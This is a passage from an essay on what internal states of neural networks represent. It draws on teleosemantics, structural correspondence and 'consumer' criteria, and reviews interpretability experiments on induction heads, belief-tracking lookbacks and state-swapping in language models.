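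This is good evidence that some of the variables located in a model are part of how it works, but it is better evidence for which algorithm the model runs than for what its states represent. Tests of generalisation might show that a state in the forecasting network stands for the change in temperature since yesterday, but they couldn't show whether it represents that change in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

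### When the most accurate model leaves no errors

The choice of translation also affects whether a network can be wrong. The altered version of the hand-built network gives the wrong answer for four of the sixteen inputs, because it treats a frown followed by a smile as a match. The original circuit mispredicts the network's output for those four inputs. The circuit with an odd gate for the faces predicts all sixteen outputs, but under that circuit the state for the faces is never wrong.

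The theorem makes this problem worse. If we define a network's task as giving whatever answers it gives, the network makes no mistakes, so it meets the fifth assumption. If it meets the others too, every algorithm with the same answers fits it exactly. One such algorithm has an odd gate for the faces. Another compares the faces correctly, but its last step takes them as input again and changes the answer whenever a smile follows a frown. We therefore can't tell from a perfect fit whether the state for the faces was wrong or a later step misused it.

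To say that the network misrepresents the faces, we need a reason to prefer a less accurate model. Generalisation provides one when errors are accidental. If a network fails on five inputs that have nothing in common, we could write an exact model that lists the five as exceptions, but the list wouldn't help us predict new failures. We lose little by using the simpler model and calling the five cases mistakes.

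With systematic errors, generalisation supports the opposite conclusion. If we give the altered network arrows instead of faces, with 1 for up and 0 for down, it will treat "down, then up" as a match. The exact circuit predicts this and the original circuit doesn't. Similarly, if a unit in an image classifier responds to nearly every fox, "dog or fox" will predict its activity on new pictures better than "dog" will. So if we choose contents only for their predictive value, a network's most consistent mistakes don't count as mistakes. This is awkward because consistent mistakes are often the ones people most want to find.

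The original circuit is a better guide to the altered network's future if more training would move the network towards that circuit, but the direction depends on who does the training. A kennel would train the classifier's unit to ignore foxes, while a poultry farmer would train it to detect them. The present causal structure is the same in both cases, so the reason for calling the response to a fox an error must come from something else, such as the unit's earlier training or its users' purposes.

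### Likeness between a state and its target

Some philosophers base content on a different kind of structure. A street map represents a city partly because distances on the paper match distances between the streets. There is a structural correspondence between two sets of things if we can pair their members so that relations within one set preserve relations within the other. In symbols, if f pairs each internal state with a thing in the world, then for any two states a and b,

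R(a, b) if and only if S(f(a), f(b)),

where R is a relation between states and S is a relation between things. The two relations don't have to be the same. Place cells in a rat's brain, for instance, are each most active when the animal is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places have strong connections. Here, strength of connection corresponds to nearness in space.

This approach is attractive because the same likeness could both fix what a state represents and explain why that state is useful. An accurate map gets a traveller to the right street because of the features that make it a map of that city. If a network's states worked this way, their content would explain the network's success and wouldn't be just a label.

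Researchers have found such correspondences in language models. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues compared the activations that colour words produce in BERT and two similar models with a standard map of how colours look to people. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations. The match was modest but too close to be explained by chance. Gurnee and Tegmark later found directions in other language models along which the activations for historical events tend to fall in date order.

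Likeness in structure is too easy to find to settle which content a state has. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised this objection to Bertrand Russell's claim that we know only the structure of the physical world. He pointed out that any collection of things can have any structure, provided it has enough members and we can choose which relations to count. For example, we could pair a model's activations for "apple", "Tuesday" and "justice" with Lisbon, Madrid and Paris. If we then define one activation as being "left of" another whenever its city is further west, the activations have the same order as the cities on a map. The theorem about neural networks relies on a similar freedom to choose the translation after we know what result we want.

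We could exclude this example by counting only relations that we can define without mentioning the cities, such as the distance between two vectors. But a model has many vectors and many such relations, and some will resemble something in the world by accident.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, therefore argues that a correspondence grounds content only if the system exploits it in a way that explains its success at a task. In Lee and Calder's summary, which he quotes, the task's outcome must depend on a component that resembles what the task is about, and success must depend on how close the resemblance is. Some models of how rats plan routes meet this condition. In these models, the brain uses the connections between place cells to find a short path before the animal moves, so we would expect the rat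 to take worse routes if the connections misrepresented its surroundings. The match between "justice" and Paris fails the condition because none of the language model's answers would get worse if we paired the activations with different cities.

This requirement gives structural correspondence a causal role that mere likeness lacks. It also shows that findings like those about colours and dates leave open two other explanations, which Williams describes. The correspondence might be a coincidence that has nothing to do with the model's behaviour, or the model might exploit a likeness to something else that happens to have a similar structure.

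For a model trained only on text, the way people write is an obvious candidate for that something else. People tend to use words for similar colours in similar sentences, so activations that resemble this pattern of use will also resemble the colours to some degree. The two patterns may differ in places. Red and green look very different, for example, but writers often mention them together because of traffic lights. If the activations for "red" and "green" were unusually close, they would fit the way people use the words better than the way the colours look.

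Williams takes seriously the possibility that models trained on text represent the world, but he thinks the case for it has to overcome the fact that their inputs and outputs are only words, so they may not perform the right kind of task. What success requires depends on how we describe the task. If the task is to predict the next word, success may require only a likeness to patterns of word use, but if it is to tell a decorator which two paints will look alike on a wall, success depends on how the colours look. The same activations could produce the same answer in both cases, so the model's causal structure doesn't determine which description is correct.

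## What makes a component a consumer of content

A mail sorter reads "12 rue Garibaldi, Lyon" on an envelope and drops it into the bin for Lyon without reading the letter inside. If we took two envelopes addressed to different cities, swapping their addresses would change which bins they went into, but swapping the letters inside would not. So the sorter uses the content of the address but only routes the content of the letter.

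Whether a mail sorter is a consumer of the address on an envelope depends partly on how we describe his task. Suppose somebody writes "Lyon" on a letter to a friend who has moved to Lille, and the sorter puts it in the Lyon bin. He has succeeded if his task is to match envelopes to bins, even though the address is wrong. If his task is to help letters reach the right people, he has failed because the address is wrong. A consumer's success has to depend on whether the state it responds to is correct, so the sorter is a consumer of the address only under the second description.

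An attention head in a transformer could use one content and route another. If its task is to find the country in a sentence, the scores that determine where it copies from might depend only on whether a word names a country, while the copied vector also carries information about which country it is, such as France. The head would then use the content "country" and route the content "France", so whether it is a consumer or a router depends on which content we mean.

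### Millikan's producers and consumers

In 1984, the philosopher Ruth Millikan gave consumers a central place in the theory of content. *Teleosemantics*, a chapter in *How Biology Shapes Philosophy*, illustrates her account with the alarm calls of monkeys. The monkeys run into the trees when they hear the call for a leopard, look up at the call for an eagle, and look down at the call for a snake. The monkey that calls is the producer, and the monkeys that respond are the consumers. A call represents the situation in which the consumers' response would help them survive.

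What a call represents can differ from what usually causes it. Suppose monkeys give nine out of ten leopard calls when they see only a moving shadow. Running up a tree protects a monkey from a leopard but wastes effort if there is only a shadow. On Millikan's account, the call still represents a leopard, not "leopard or shadow", and is wrong nine times out of ten.

According to Pierre Jacob's *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery*, a sign can be an intentional representation only if it stands between a sender that produces it and a receiver that uses it, and the sender and receiver have evolved together. Millikan calls some signs pushmi-pullyu representations because they both describe a situation and direct a response. A monkey's leopard call is an example, since it describes a danger and sends other monkeys up a tree.

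Teleological theories of content differ on whether the relevant functions belong to the systems that use a representation or to those that produce it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. This difference can affect what a frog's internal state represents. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) mentions studies suggesting that frogs hunt cardboard cutouts just as they hunt worms, if the cutouts have roughly the same shape and movements. If content depends on what the frog's visual system can pick out, the frog's internal state represents something with that shape and movement, so it is correct about the cardboard.

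If content depends on consumers, we still have to choose which consumer counts. The muscles that aim the frog's tongue succeed when the tongue hits its target, even if the target is cardboard, whereas the frog's digestion needs food. Millikan's theory favours food as the content, because catching cardboard never helped a frog survive, but this means judging the muscles by their contribution to a wider task. The same issue arose with the sorter, who was a consumer of the address only relative to the wider task of delivering letters.

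### What consumes a word's vector

In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, a talk abstract from Umeå University, Mallory applies a consumer-based theory to word2vec, an algorithm that Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013. Word2vec produces embeddings, the vectors that stand for words inside a network. The abstract presents it as a relatively simple place to begin, with no attention heads and no fine-tuning.

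Word2vec trains a small network to predict which words occur near each other. In one version, each word w has a vector v_w, and each possible neighbour c has a separate vector u_c. The network gives the neighbour c the probability

P(c | w) = exp(u_c · v_w) / Σ_k exp(u_k · v_w),

where exp(x) means eˣ and the sum covers every word k in the vocabulary. Gradient descent adjusts both sets of vectors to make the words that really occur nearby more probable.

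Suppose the only possible neighbours are "cup" and "engine", with u_cup = (1, 0) and u_engine = (0, 1), and training has given "tea" the vector (2, 0) and "car" the vector (0, 2). For "tea", the two dot products are 2 and 0, so the probability of "cup" is e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88. If we replace the vector for "tea" with the one for "car", the probability of "cup" falls to about 0.12.

In this network, training produces the vector for "tea", and the part that calculates the probabilities consumes it. The consumer does well if "cup" makes up about 88% of the neighbours of "tea" in the text, and badly if it makes up only 12%. The vector can therefore be correct or incorrect about the text. This fits Mallory's conclusion that the descriptive contents of embeddings are facts about the contexts in which words appear. Mallory also classes embeddings as pushmi-pullyu representations, and this vector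 both describes the neighbours of "tea" and directs the calculation towards "cup".

This content is not about tea itself, because the network would predict just as well if tea didn't exist, as long as people wrote about it in the same way. Without using a theory of content, *Don't Blame Distributional Semantics if it can't do Entailment* (2019) makes the similar point that such vectors contain the information that was useful for the prediction task.

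Mallory also argues that embeddings meet Millikan's conditions for iconic representation, because transforming one embedding into another corresponds to a transformation of what they represent. In the small example, a regular change in a word's vector corresponds to a regular change in the contexts it describes. The odds of "cup" over "engine" are exp((u_cup − u_engine) · v_w), so adding (1, 0) to any word's vector multiplies those odds by e, about 2.7. For "tea", they rise from about 7 to about 20.

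It is less clear whether the closeness of two embeddings represents anything. The vectors for "tea" and "coffee" will be close together if the words have similar neighbours, but the network never compares them. It only multiplies each word's vector with the separate vectors for its neighbours. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, holds that a relation between vehicles represents a relation between things only if some operation uses it. Attention heads perform such an operation when they calculate dot products between vectors at different positions. By this standard, the closeness of two vectors could represent something in one network and nothing in another.

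A vector can also acquire a new consumer. After training, engineers usually discard the neighbour vectors and use the others in a different program. Suppose an online shop widens its customers' searches to include words with similar vectors. "Hot" and "cold" occur in similar contexts, so a search for hot drinks brings up iced tea. The vector for "hot" still accurately reflects the word's contexts, but the shop's program uses it to find words that customers treat as interchangeable, and "cold" is not one of them. If the consumer determines the content, the vector now represents something different, and does so inaccurately. One could also say that its content is unchanged and the shop is misusing it.

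A model that uses a set of embeddings may not use every pattern in them. *Mechanistic?* (2024) reports that critics soon found interesting properties of embeddings that did not correlate with the behaviour of the models using them. The geometry of embeddings also turned out to reflect word frequency more than meaning.

### Five possible criteria

A look-up table is a useful test case for theories of consumers. Suppose a machine replaces the mail sorter and has a list of complete addresses, each with a bin number beside it. The machine compares the characters on an envelope with the list until it finds an exact match, then drops the envelope into the bin with that number. Every address in Lyon has its own line and its own "7".

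| Criterion | The sorter and the address | The sorter and the letter | The machine and the address |
|---|---|---|---|
| The response varies with the state | Yes | Only with the letter's weight | Yes |
| Success depends on the state being correct | Yes, if the task is delivery | No | Yes, if the task is delivery |
| The same state serves many tasks | Not for the sorter alone | No | Not for this machine alone |
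| One common cause lies behind a whole pattern of responses | Yes | No | No |
| The response survives a change of vehicle that keeps the content | Yes, within limits | Yes, but trivially | No |

Components whose response varies with a state are easy to find, but the response may not depend on the state's content. If the sorter puts heavy envelopes on a separate cart, the letters inside affect what he does through their weight rather than their meaning. A response can also seem to vary with the right content but depend on something else. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, recalls Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. Asked for 7 × 2, Hans tapped his hoof fourteen times. His taps varied with the question, but only because he was following subtle cues his handler gave unintentionally. Grzankowski concludes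 that good answers aren't enough to show intelligence and that we have to examine how a system produces them.

Requiring a consumer's success to depend on the content being correct excludes the letter. The machine still qualifies because, like the sorter, it sends the letter to the wrong place if the address is wrong. People who think a mere table can't use content will therefore want a stricter criterion.

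Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects to the success criterion for a different reason. A visitor who always holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but it is still a map of Toronto. So Yetman thinks that a representation must enable robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances, and that this can include robust failure. But the visitor's results still depend on whether the map is correct. If the city had been printed upside down on the map, the visitor's mistake would cancel the printer's and the visitor would arrive. We could therefore accept Yetman's example and require only that the outcome depend on whether the state is correct.

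Yetman also describes a map that shows the highways correctly and gets everything else wrong. A driver who uses only the highways does as well with this map as with a perfect one. The example is much less troubling if we count the driver as a consumer only of what the map shows about the highways, rather than of the map as a whole.

Yetman wants representations to help explain behaviour across a range of tasks, and so objects to tying them to a single task, as Harding's use criterion does. The map should help its owner get from any part of Toronto to any other. This is a good reason to value states that serve many purposes, but it doesn't tell us which components are consumers. Other people use the address for other tasks, such as finding the right house, but the sorter would still use it if they didn't. The post office could also give several machines the same list of addresses, with a different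 second column for each machine, and the machines would still be look-up tables.

### One cause behind many responses

The look-up machine fails the common-cause criterion because each address has its own entry. If the post office moves Lyon from bin 7 to bin 9, the sorter needs to learn only one new fact to redirect every envelope for Lyon. Changing one entry in the machine redirects the mail for only one address.

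In 1990, the philosopher Martin Davies called this kind of organisation causal systematicity. He wanted to describe a way of knowing a rule that requires more than behaving as if one followed it, but less than having it written down. For example, a network that tells cats from dogs might conform to both a rule about pointed ears and one about slit pupils without either rule describing how it works. Davies asks whether the transitions that fit a common pattern also share "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor".

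Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies this idea to language models. Two networks that complete sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin" could give the same answers but respond differently to interventions. If a network has memorised every sentence separately, intervening on one memorised sentence changes only that answer. If a single state underlies all its answers about the Eiffel Tower, changing that state should change all of them but leave those about the Brandenburg Gate alone.

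Davies set two other conditions. We must be able to describe the inputs and outputs in terms of what they represent. Inputs with a similar meaning must also share some physical property that leads the network to process them in the same way. He thought networks with distributed states failed the second condition. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" may differ from the pattern in "a cup of coffee", so there may be no shared property for a common mechanism to respond to.

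Budding replies that the patterns don't have to be identical, because language models give similar inputs nearby vectors, which can then go through the same processing. However, later layers can treat two nearby vectors differently if, say, they lie on opposite sides of a threshold, so closeness makes a common cause more likely but doesn't guarantee one. Budding also relies on interventions, and takes experiments that edited facts in a language model as preliminary evidence of common causes.

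A common cause may also respond to something other than the content a researcher has in mind. Budding describes an image classifier that recognised horses because every picture of a horse in its training data had a watermark. Its "horse" answers shared a cause, but that cause responded to the watermark, not to horses. Budding also follows Davies in not requiring the common cause to represent anything. So we can infer from causal systematicity that a network handles a whole group of cases together, but we need something else to determine what content it uses.

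It doesn't exclude all look-up tables either. Suppose we give the sorting machine two lists, one that pairs each address with a city and one that pairs each city with a bin. "Lyon, 7" now appears only once, and if we change it to "Lyon, 9", the machine sends all of Lyon's mail to bin 9. The machine still only looks things up, but it has an intermediate state for Lyon that helps produce its response to every Lyon address. This suggests that the important difference is in how a table is organised.

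### New vehicles and new cases

The sorter can read "Lyon" in capitals, in a child's handwriting or on a printed label, and he may recognise the city from the postcode alone. His response stays the same even though the vehicle changes. The simple machine rejects any spelling that isn't on its list.

This criterion has to allow for limits. The sorter might be unable to read an address in Georgian script, and the monkeys would ignore somebody who shouted "leopard" in English. The criterion also has to be combined with the requirement that the response vary with content. Rewriting the letter inside an envelope in another language doesn't change where the sorter puts the envelope, but neither does replacing the letter with a different one.

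In neural stitching, which Baker and colleagues describe, researchers feed the activations from one network into the later layers of another and measure how well the second network performs. If it still does well, the two networks had compatible representations. Researchers often train an extra layer to translate between the networks, which makes the result harder to interpret. The second network may respond correctly only because the extra layer has converted the content into activation patterns that the second network already uses.

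Yetman treats the ability to handle new cases as the main sign that a system isn't a look-up table. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 can't give the answer to 13 × 12, but someone who understands numbers and how to combine them can work it out. Yetman offers four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit this information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

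Someone could object that language models are tables with approximate matching, which can also handle new cases. Yetman imagines a translation program that divides English words into pairs of letters. It has stored "kitten", which contains "ki", "it" and "tt", with the French word *chaton*. When it first encounters "kitty", it finds the same three pairs and outputs *chaton* again. Yetman replies that such a program still uses representations, because the stored groups of letter pairs represent features of the input.

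This reply seems right, but the stored group represents spelling, not kittens. The program would also translate "kittiwake", the name of a gull, as *chaton*. Yetman's argument allows for this because it leaves open whether language models represent features of text or of the wider world. Generalising to new cases shows that a component uses some content, and its mistakes help show which content it uses.

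### Usable and used

Baker and colleagues distinguish four properties that people often run together when they call an internal state a representation:

- It carries information about something.
- The information is useful for the system's goals.
- The information is in a format that the system could use.
- The system actually uses it.

The envelope illustrates all four. A birthday card carries information about the recipient's age, but the sorter has no use for it. If the sender has written the recipient's new address only inside the card, the address would be useful to the sorter, but he can't get at it. The picture on the stamp is easy to see but irrelevant to delivery. The postcode on the front is useful and legible, but the sorter may still ignore it and read only the name of the city.

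Yetman measures information by how much a state reduces uncertainty:

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R).

H(z) is the uncertainty, or entropy, of the feature z, and H(z | R) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the state R. The difference is the information R carries about z. If half the recipients live in Lyon and half in Lille, H(z) is 1 bit. Addresses that are always right carry the full bit, and addresses that give the wrong city one time in ten carry about 0.53 bits. These amounts are the same whether or not anyone reads the addresses, so we can't use them to determine whether there is a consumer.

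The format of the information matters too. Signals from the retina contain enough information to identify an object, but Baker and colleagues point out that the brain has to process them a great deal before a simple decoder could identify it. Whether a format is usable depends on what is using it, just as an encrypted file is readable only to somebody with the key. A probe's success shows that the probe can use the activations, but the network's later layers may not be able to.

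Baker and colleagues use these properties to separate three ways of thinking about representations, without ranking them: as information, as usable information and as information that a system actually uses. An engineer building a new program from a network's activations needs to know what information is usable, whereas somebody explaining the network's present behaviour needs to know what information it uses. Even when a system clearly uses a state, the state's content may be unclear. Baker and colleagues note that scientists have known for decades which part of the frog's brain is responsible for its attacks on prey, but still disagree about the format and content of that part's states.

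A component that actually uses content can also misuse it. Someone who puts on prism glasses that shift the visual scene will at first reach to one side of a cup. The visual system still has good information about where the cup is, but the movement doesn't match it. The sorter could make a similar mistake. There is a Saint-Denis near Paris and another on the island of Réunion. If he reads a correct address on Réunion but puts the letter in the bin for the Paris suburbs, the mistake is his, not the sender's. A consumer's failure therefore doesn't by itself show that the state it used was incorrect.

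### Whether a consumer has to set its own standard

The five criteria don't specify who or what must set the standard of success. The post office decides what counts as good sorting, natural selection set the standard for the monkeys, and engineers chose what word2vec should predict. But some people may feel that a component can't really use content if its success matters only to somebody else.

The best argument for this view is that success and failure can make no difference to the component. The sorting machine goes through the same kind of steps whether the address it reads is right or wrong. If the address is wrong, a customer misses an invitation and the post office gets a complaint, but nothing happens to the machine. In contrast, a monkey that climbs a tree when a leopard is nearby may survive because the call was correct. On this argument, the monkey uses the call's content, while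 the machine is a tool through which people use the content of addresses. Someone who agrees with Rescorla that systems with only derived content respond only to syntax would probably find this persuasive.

However, it is hard to name any component that sets its own standard. The monkeys didn't choose survival as the test of their alarm calls, and the parts of a monkey's brain are even less able to choose their functions. Even if the sorter didn't care whether letters arrived, he would have to read the addresses to keep his job. If consumers had to set their own standards, at most whole agents would qualify, and we could no longer use the idea to explain how an agent's parts work. Millikan's own theory doesn't require this of tools. In Jacob's example, a screwdriver inherits the function of driving a particular screw from its user's intention.

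A defender of the requirement could say that a brain area doesn't need its own standard if it belongs to an animal that has one. This version is better, but it makes the answer depend on where we draw the boundary of the larger system. The sorting machine belongs to a post office, whose staff have standards and act on them. We would need a reason to count the animal but not the post office.

The difference between the monkey and the machine may be that success affects what the monkey does later, at minimum because failure can kill it and end its responses. A component can be sensitive to success in this way without setting the standard for success. While word2vec is training, each poor prediction changes the vectors and therefore later predictions, even though engineers decided what counts as poor. Once training stops, its mistakes no longer affect later predictions.

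This difference is important, but it seems to concern learning more than use. If the sorter hears complaints about the mail for Réunion, he will start checking the postcodes on letters for Saint-Denis. The complaints make him better at using addresses, but he was already using them.

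## Experiments on moving and using content in language models

### Copying tokens and copying meanings

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found that language models have some attention heads that copy text token by token and others that copy whole words. Similarly, someone copying a sentence in an alphabet she can't read has to go letter by letter. If she knows the language, she can take in whole words, but she is then more likely to write something that means the same without matching the original exactly. The study covered four models with about seven or eight billion parameters: Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b.

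Earlier researchers had found induction heads, which help a model continue a passage it has seen before. A model might read "waxwing" as three tokens, "w", "ax" and "wing". When "w" appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier "ax" and makes it more probable as the next token. This works just as well for nonsense. But it is hard to see how it could help a model translate the French *pommes de terre* as "potatoes", because the French and English tokens don't line up.

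To find heads that copy whole words, Feucht and colleagues gave each model some random tokens and then a word or name, followed by the same random tokens again. They measured how much each head, just before the word was due to recur, raised the probability of the word's second token. If c₂ is that token, the head's score is the average, over 1,024 words and names, of

P(c₂ with the head's output) − P(c₂ without it).

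For the second term, the researchers used a prompt whose first half contained different tokens, so there was no word to copy. A head that copies one token at a time should help with the first token of the word but not the second. They also scored every head on how well it copied a single random token, and mostly different heads scored highest. For example, when Llama-2-7b was about to copy "windowpane", its token heads attended to the first token, "window", and its concept heads attended to the last, "ane".

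The researchers then disabled the top heads of each kind by replacing their outputs with averages from unrelated text. They gave the models lists of ten items to copy or convert, with 1,024 prompts for each task. In Llama-2-7b, the results were:

| Task | Concept heads disabled | Token heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Little change | Fails |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
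| Translating, or giving synonyms or antonyms | Much worse | Little change |

Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, but the effects of disabling token heads were less clear in Pythia. The two kinds of head were also harder to separate when every word was a single token. With 32 token heads disabled, Llama-2-7b paraphrased sentences it was supposed to copy, writing "comments on his lines" for "comments to his lines". Llama-3-8b turned a short Python loop into a more compact expression of the same idea.

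In another experiment, the researchers took the outputs of 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7b was translating "child" from Spanish into Italian. When they put these outputs into a run where the model was translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese, the model wrote the Chinese word for "child". Another group of heads carries information about the task. When the researchers moved these heads' outputs from a French–English prompt to a German–Russian one, the model still translated the German word, but into English instead of Russian.

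The later layers, which produce the translation, therefore meet two of the criteria for a consumer. Their response varies with the word that the concept heads supply, and their translation is wrong if the heads supply the wrong word. There is also some evidence that their response stays the same when the vehicle changes, because a state the model formed while reading Spanish was usable in a task that involved no Spanish. This evidence is indirect, since the researchers moved the same activations from one run to the other and didn't test whether a different pattern with the same content would produce the same response.

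It is less clear that the concept heads themselves use a word's meaning. They attend to the place where a word ends, and as far as these experiments show, they would copy "windowpane" from there as readily as "waxwing". A concept head may therefore use the content "end of a word" but only move the content "waxwing". Translation fails without these heads, but it would also fail if they only moved the word's meaning without using it.

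### Tracking what Carla believes

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses stories about characters' beliefs to study Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. In a story of this kind, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither can see inside the other's container or watch the other at work. The model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. Each experiment used 80 cases that the model answered correctly.

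Researchers found a mechanism in language models, which they call a lookback, that works like a cloakroom. An attendant pins half of a numbered ticket to a coat and gives the other half to the coat's owner. When the owner returns, the attendant matches the numbers to find the coat. The owner's half corresponds to what the researchers call the pointer, the half on the coat to the address, and the coat to the payload.

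In a transformer, an attention head does the matching. If p is the pointer and a is an address, the head computes the score

(W_Q p) · (W_K a),

where W_Q and W_K are matrices that the model learned in training. Suppose the score is 5 for the address at "coffee" and 0 for the one at "beer". If those are the only two positions, the head gives "coffee" a weight of e⁵/(e⁵ + 1), or about 99%, and copies its payload almost unmixed.

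The model doesn't use the names of the characters as ticket numbers. It uses what the researchers call ordering IDs, which record whether something came first or second in the story. In Llama-3-70B, the story of Bob and Carla goes through these stages:

| Layers | Position in the text | What the state carries |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | The names and the containers | "First" for Bob and the bottle, "second" for Carla and the cup |
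| 33–38 | The word "coffee" | The address "second person, second container", with the payload "second drink" |
| By 34 | The last token before the answer | The pointers "second person" and "second container", from the question |
| 34–52 | The last token before the answer | "Second drink", which is now a pointer itself |
| After 56 | The last token before the answer | "Coffee" |

The model uses one lookback to identify which drink the question is about and a second, between layers 52 and 56, to retrieve the word for it.

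The best evidence comes from a swap between two stories. In the second story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, and Bob comes second with another drink. The question is the same, so the right answer is "tea". The researchers copied the last token's state from this story into the original one. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer", which is wrong in both stories.

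The output "beer" is hard to explain unless the state is a pointer. If the state had carried the drink itself, the model would have output "tea". If it had carried Carla's name, the model would have retrieved her drink from the original story and output "coffee". A pointer to the first drink leads to "beer" because Bob comes first in the original story.

The heads that follow the pointer meet the success criterion, since they retrieve the wrong drink when the pointer is wrong. They also seem to meet the common-cause criterion, because the same ordering IDs work for different names, containers and drinks. Prakash and colleagues found signs of the mechanism in BigToM, a separate collection of stories. The heads use "second drink" to locate "coffee", which they move without using.

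So far, the model doesn't need to treat a belief differently from a fact, because Carla's cup really does contain coffee. A second set of stories specifies whether each character can see what the other does. When asked what Bob believes Carla's cup contains, the model should answer "coffee" if he can see her and "unknown" if he can't. The researchers copied states from the version where he can see her into the version where he can't, to find out when the answer would change.

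Copying only the states at the sentence about who can see whom worked between layers 10 and 23, and copying only those at the question and answer worked after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, both sets had to be copied together. This would be expected from a lookback, which retrieves content by matching a reference at the later position to a label at the earlier one, so changing only one of them breaks the match. The results did not establish exactly what the payload was, because with only two characters, several possibilities fit.

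### A state for the colour and a state for the question

Carla's case leaves open how a model keeps a false belief apart from the truth. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, July 2026) studied this using texts in which Anna believes a cup is blue but it is really red. A model should complete "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". The researchers tested versions of Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, and used distributed alignment search to look for the relevant directions.

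They first found a small set of directions, which they call the value slot, that controls the model's answer about which colour Anna believes in. When they used the same directions to change its answer about the real colour, the effect had 95% of its original strength in Qwen2.5-14B, 89% in Mistral-7B and 87% in OLMo-2-7B. Random directions had about 3% of the effect. The slot apparently holds a colour but no information about whether it is the believed one or the real one.

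Whether the model answers with Anna's belief or with reality depends on other directions, at the end of the question, which Steele and colleagues call a router. To find them, the researchers took a state from a text about someone's belief involving a different object and colour, such as a green hat. They inserted part of that state into a question that the model would normally answer with the cup's real colour. The model switched to "blue", Anna's belief about the cup, in 100% of cases, whereas it should have said "green" if the inserted part had carried a colour. A similar swap using texts about reality switched the answer from Anna's belief to the cup's real colour.

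The belief router and the reality router are largely separate. When the researchers used one in place of the other, it had at most 28% of the proper effect, under the 30% limit they had set before testing Mistral and OLMo. Flexible searches can find directions that work in a swap even though the model doesn't normally use them, so the researchers also removed the routers from ordinary runs without inserting anything. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy fell from 96% to 0% on questions about beliefs and from 100% to 2% on questions about reality.

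A linear probe on the colour's token could distinguish the believed colour from the real one, with perfect accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The token therefore carried information about belief and reality, but the slot that controlled the colour didn't depend on it. A researcher who relied on the probe would have looked for the distinction in the wrong place.

How a belief gets into the slot makes little difference. Some texts state what Anna believes, while others say only that she saw somebody paint the cup blue and didn't see it repainted. Directions found with one kind of text controlled the answers for the other kind at 74% to 97% of full strength in the base models, although one figure fell to 47% in a version of Qwen trained to follow instructions.

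The value slot meets a modest version of the criterion that the same state should serve many tasks, since it is used for questions about both beliefs and facts. The routers fit this report's definition of a router only with respect to colour, because they work the same way whether the colour they select is "blue" or "green", but depend on whether the question is about belief or reality. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a router found with the word "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced".

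The experiment also separates two kinds of wrong answer. If Anna believes the cup is blue but the model answers that she thinks it is red, the model may have stored the wrong colour for her belief, or it may have stored "blue" correctly and then retrieved the cup's actual colour instead. The second mistake is like that of the mail sorter who reads a correct address but chooses the wrong Saint-Denis.

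These results come from a few short templates, and the base models needed examples in the prompt to reliably answer questions about reality. One of the researchers' checks on the inserted states also failed in Qwen. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether any of these states is one of the model's own beliefs.

### Swapping Texas for California

A lookback could fetch "coffee" without using any information about coffee. In their 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues studied a question that seems to require more than fetching a word. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", though the text doesn't mention that Dallas is in Texas. They found an internal state for Texas, and when they replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

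Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, describe this result and test the same question in Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model with 34 layers. They started with 46 questions about American cities and 51 about cities elsewhere, and kept the 25 and 30, respectively, that the model answered correctly. Many of its wrong answers were the intermediate step, such as "Florida" for the capital of the state containing Tampa.

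They found the state for Texas with the Jacobian lens, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues published in July 2026. For each layer, the lens has a matrix J that describes how a small change in that layer's activations changes the model's output, on average over many prompts. If u is the vector that the model uses to score the word "Texas" at its last layer, the lens's direction for Texas is Jᵀu, scaled to length one. On average, a push in this direction raises the score for "Texas" more than a push of the same size in any other direction.

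With these directions for Texas and California, d_T and d_C, Zahedi and colleagues replaced the activation vector h at the word "Dallas" with

h − (h · d_T)d_T + 4|h · d_T|d_C.

The second term removes the part of h that points towards Texas, and the third adds four times as much in the direction of California. At the best layer, this kind of swap produced the new capital in 92% of 40 pairs of American questions and 98% of the pairs from other countries, while random changes never did. Swapping the city instead, so that "Dallas" became "Oakland", worked in only 65% and 85% of the pairs, respectively.

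The factor of four may push the activations outside their normal range, which is a reason for caution. But Zahedi and colleagues also copied the whole vector from a run about Oakland, a vector the model produces by itself, and this changed the answer about as often.

The layers that produce the capital therefore look like consumers of the content "Texas". The capital they produce varies with the state, and it is wrong if the state is California when the question is about Dallas. The experimenters did not insert the answer directly, since they inserted California and the model produced Sacramento.

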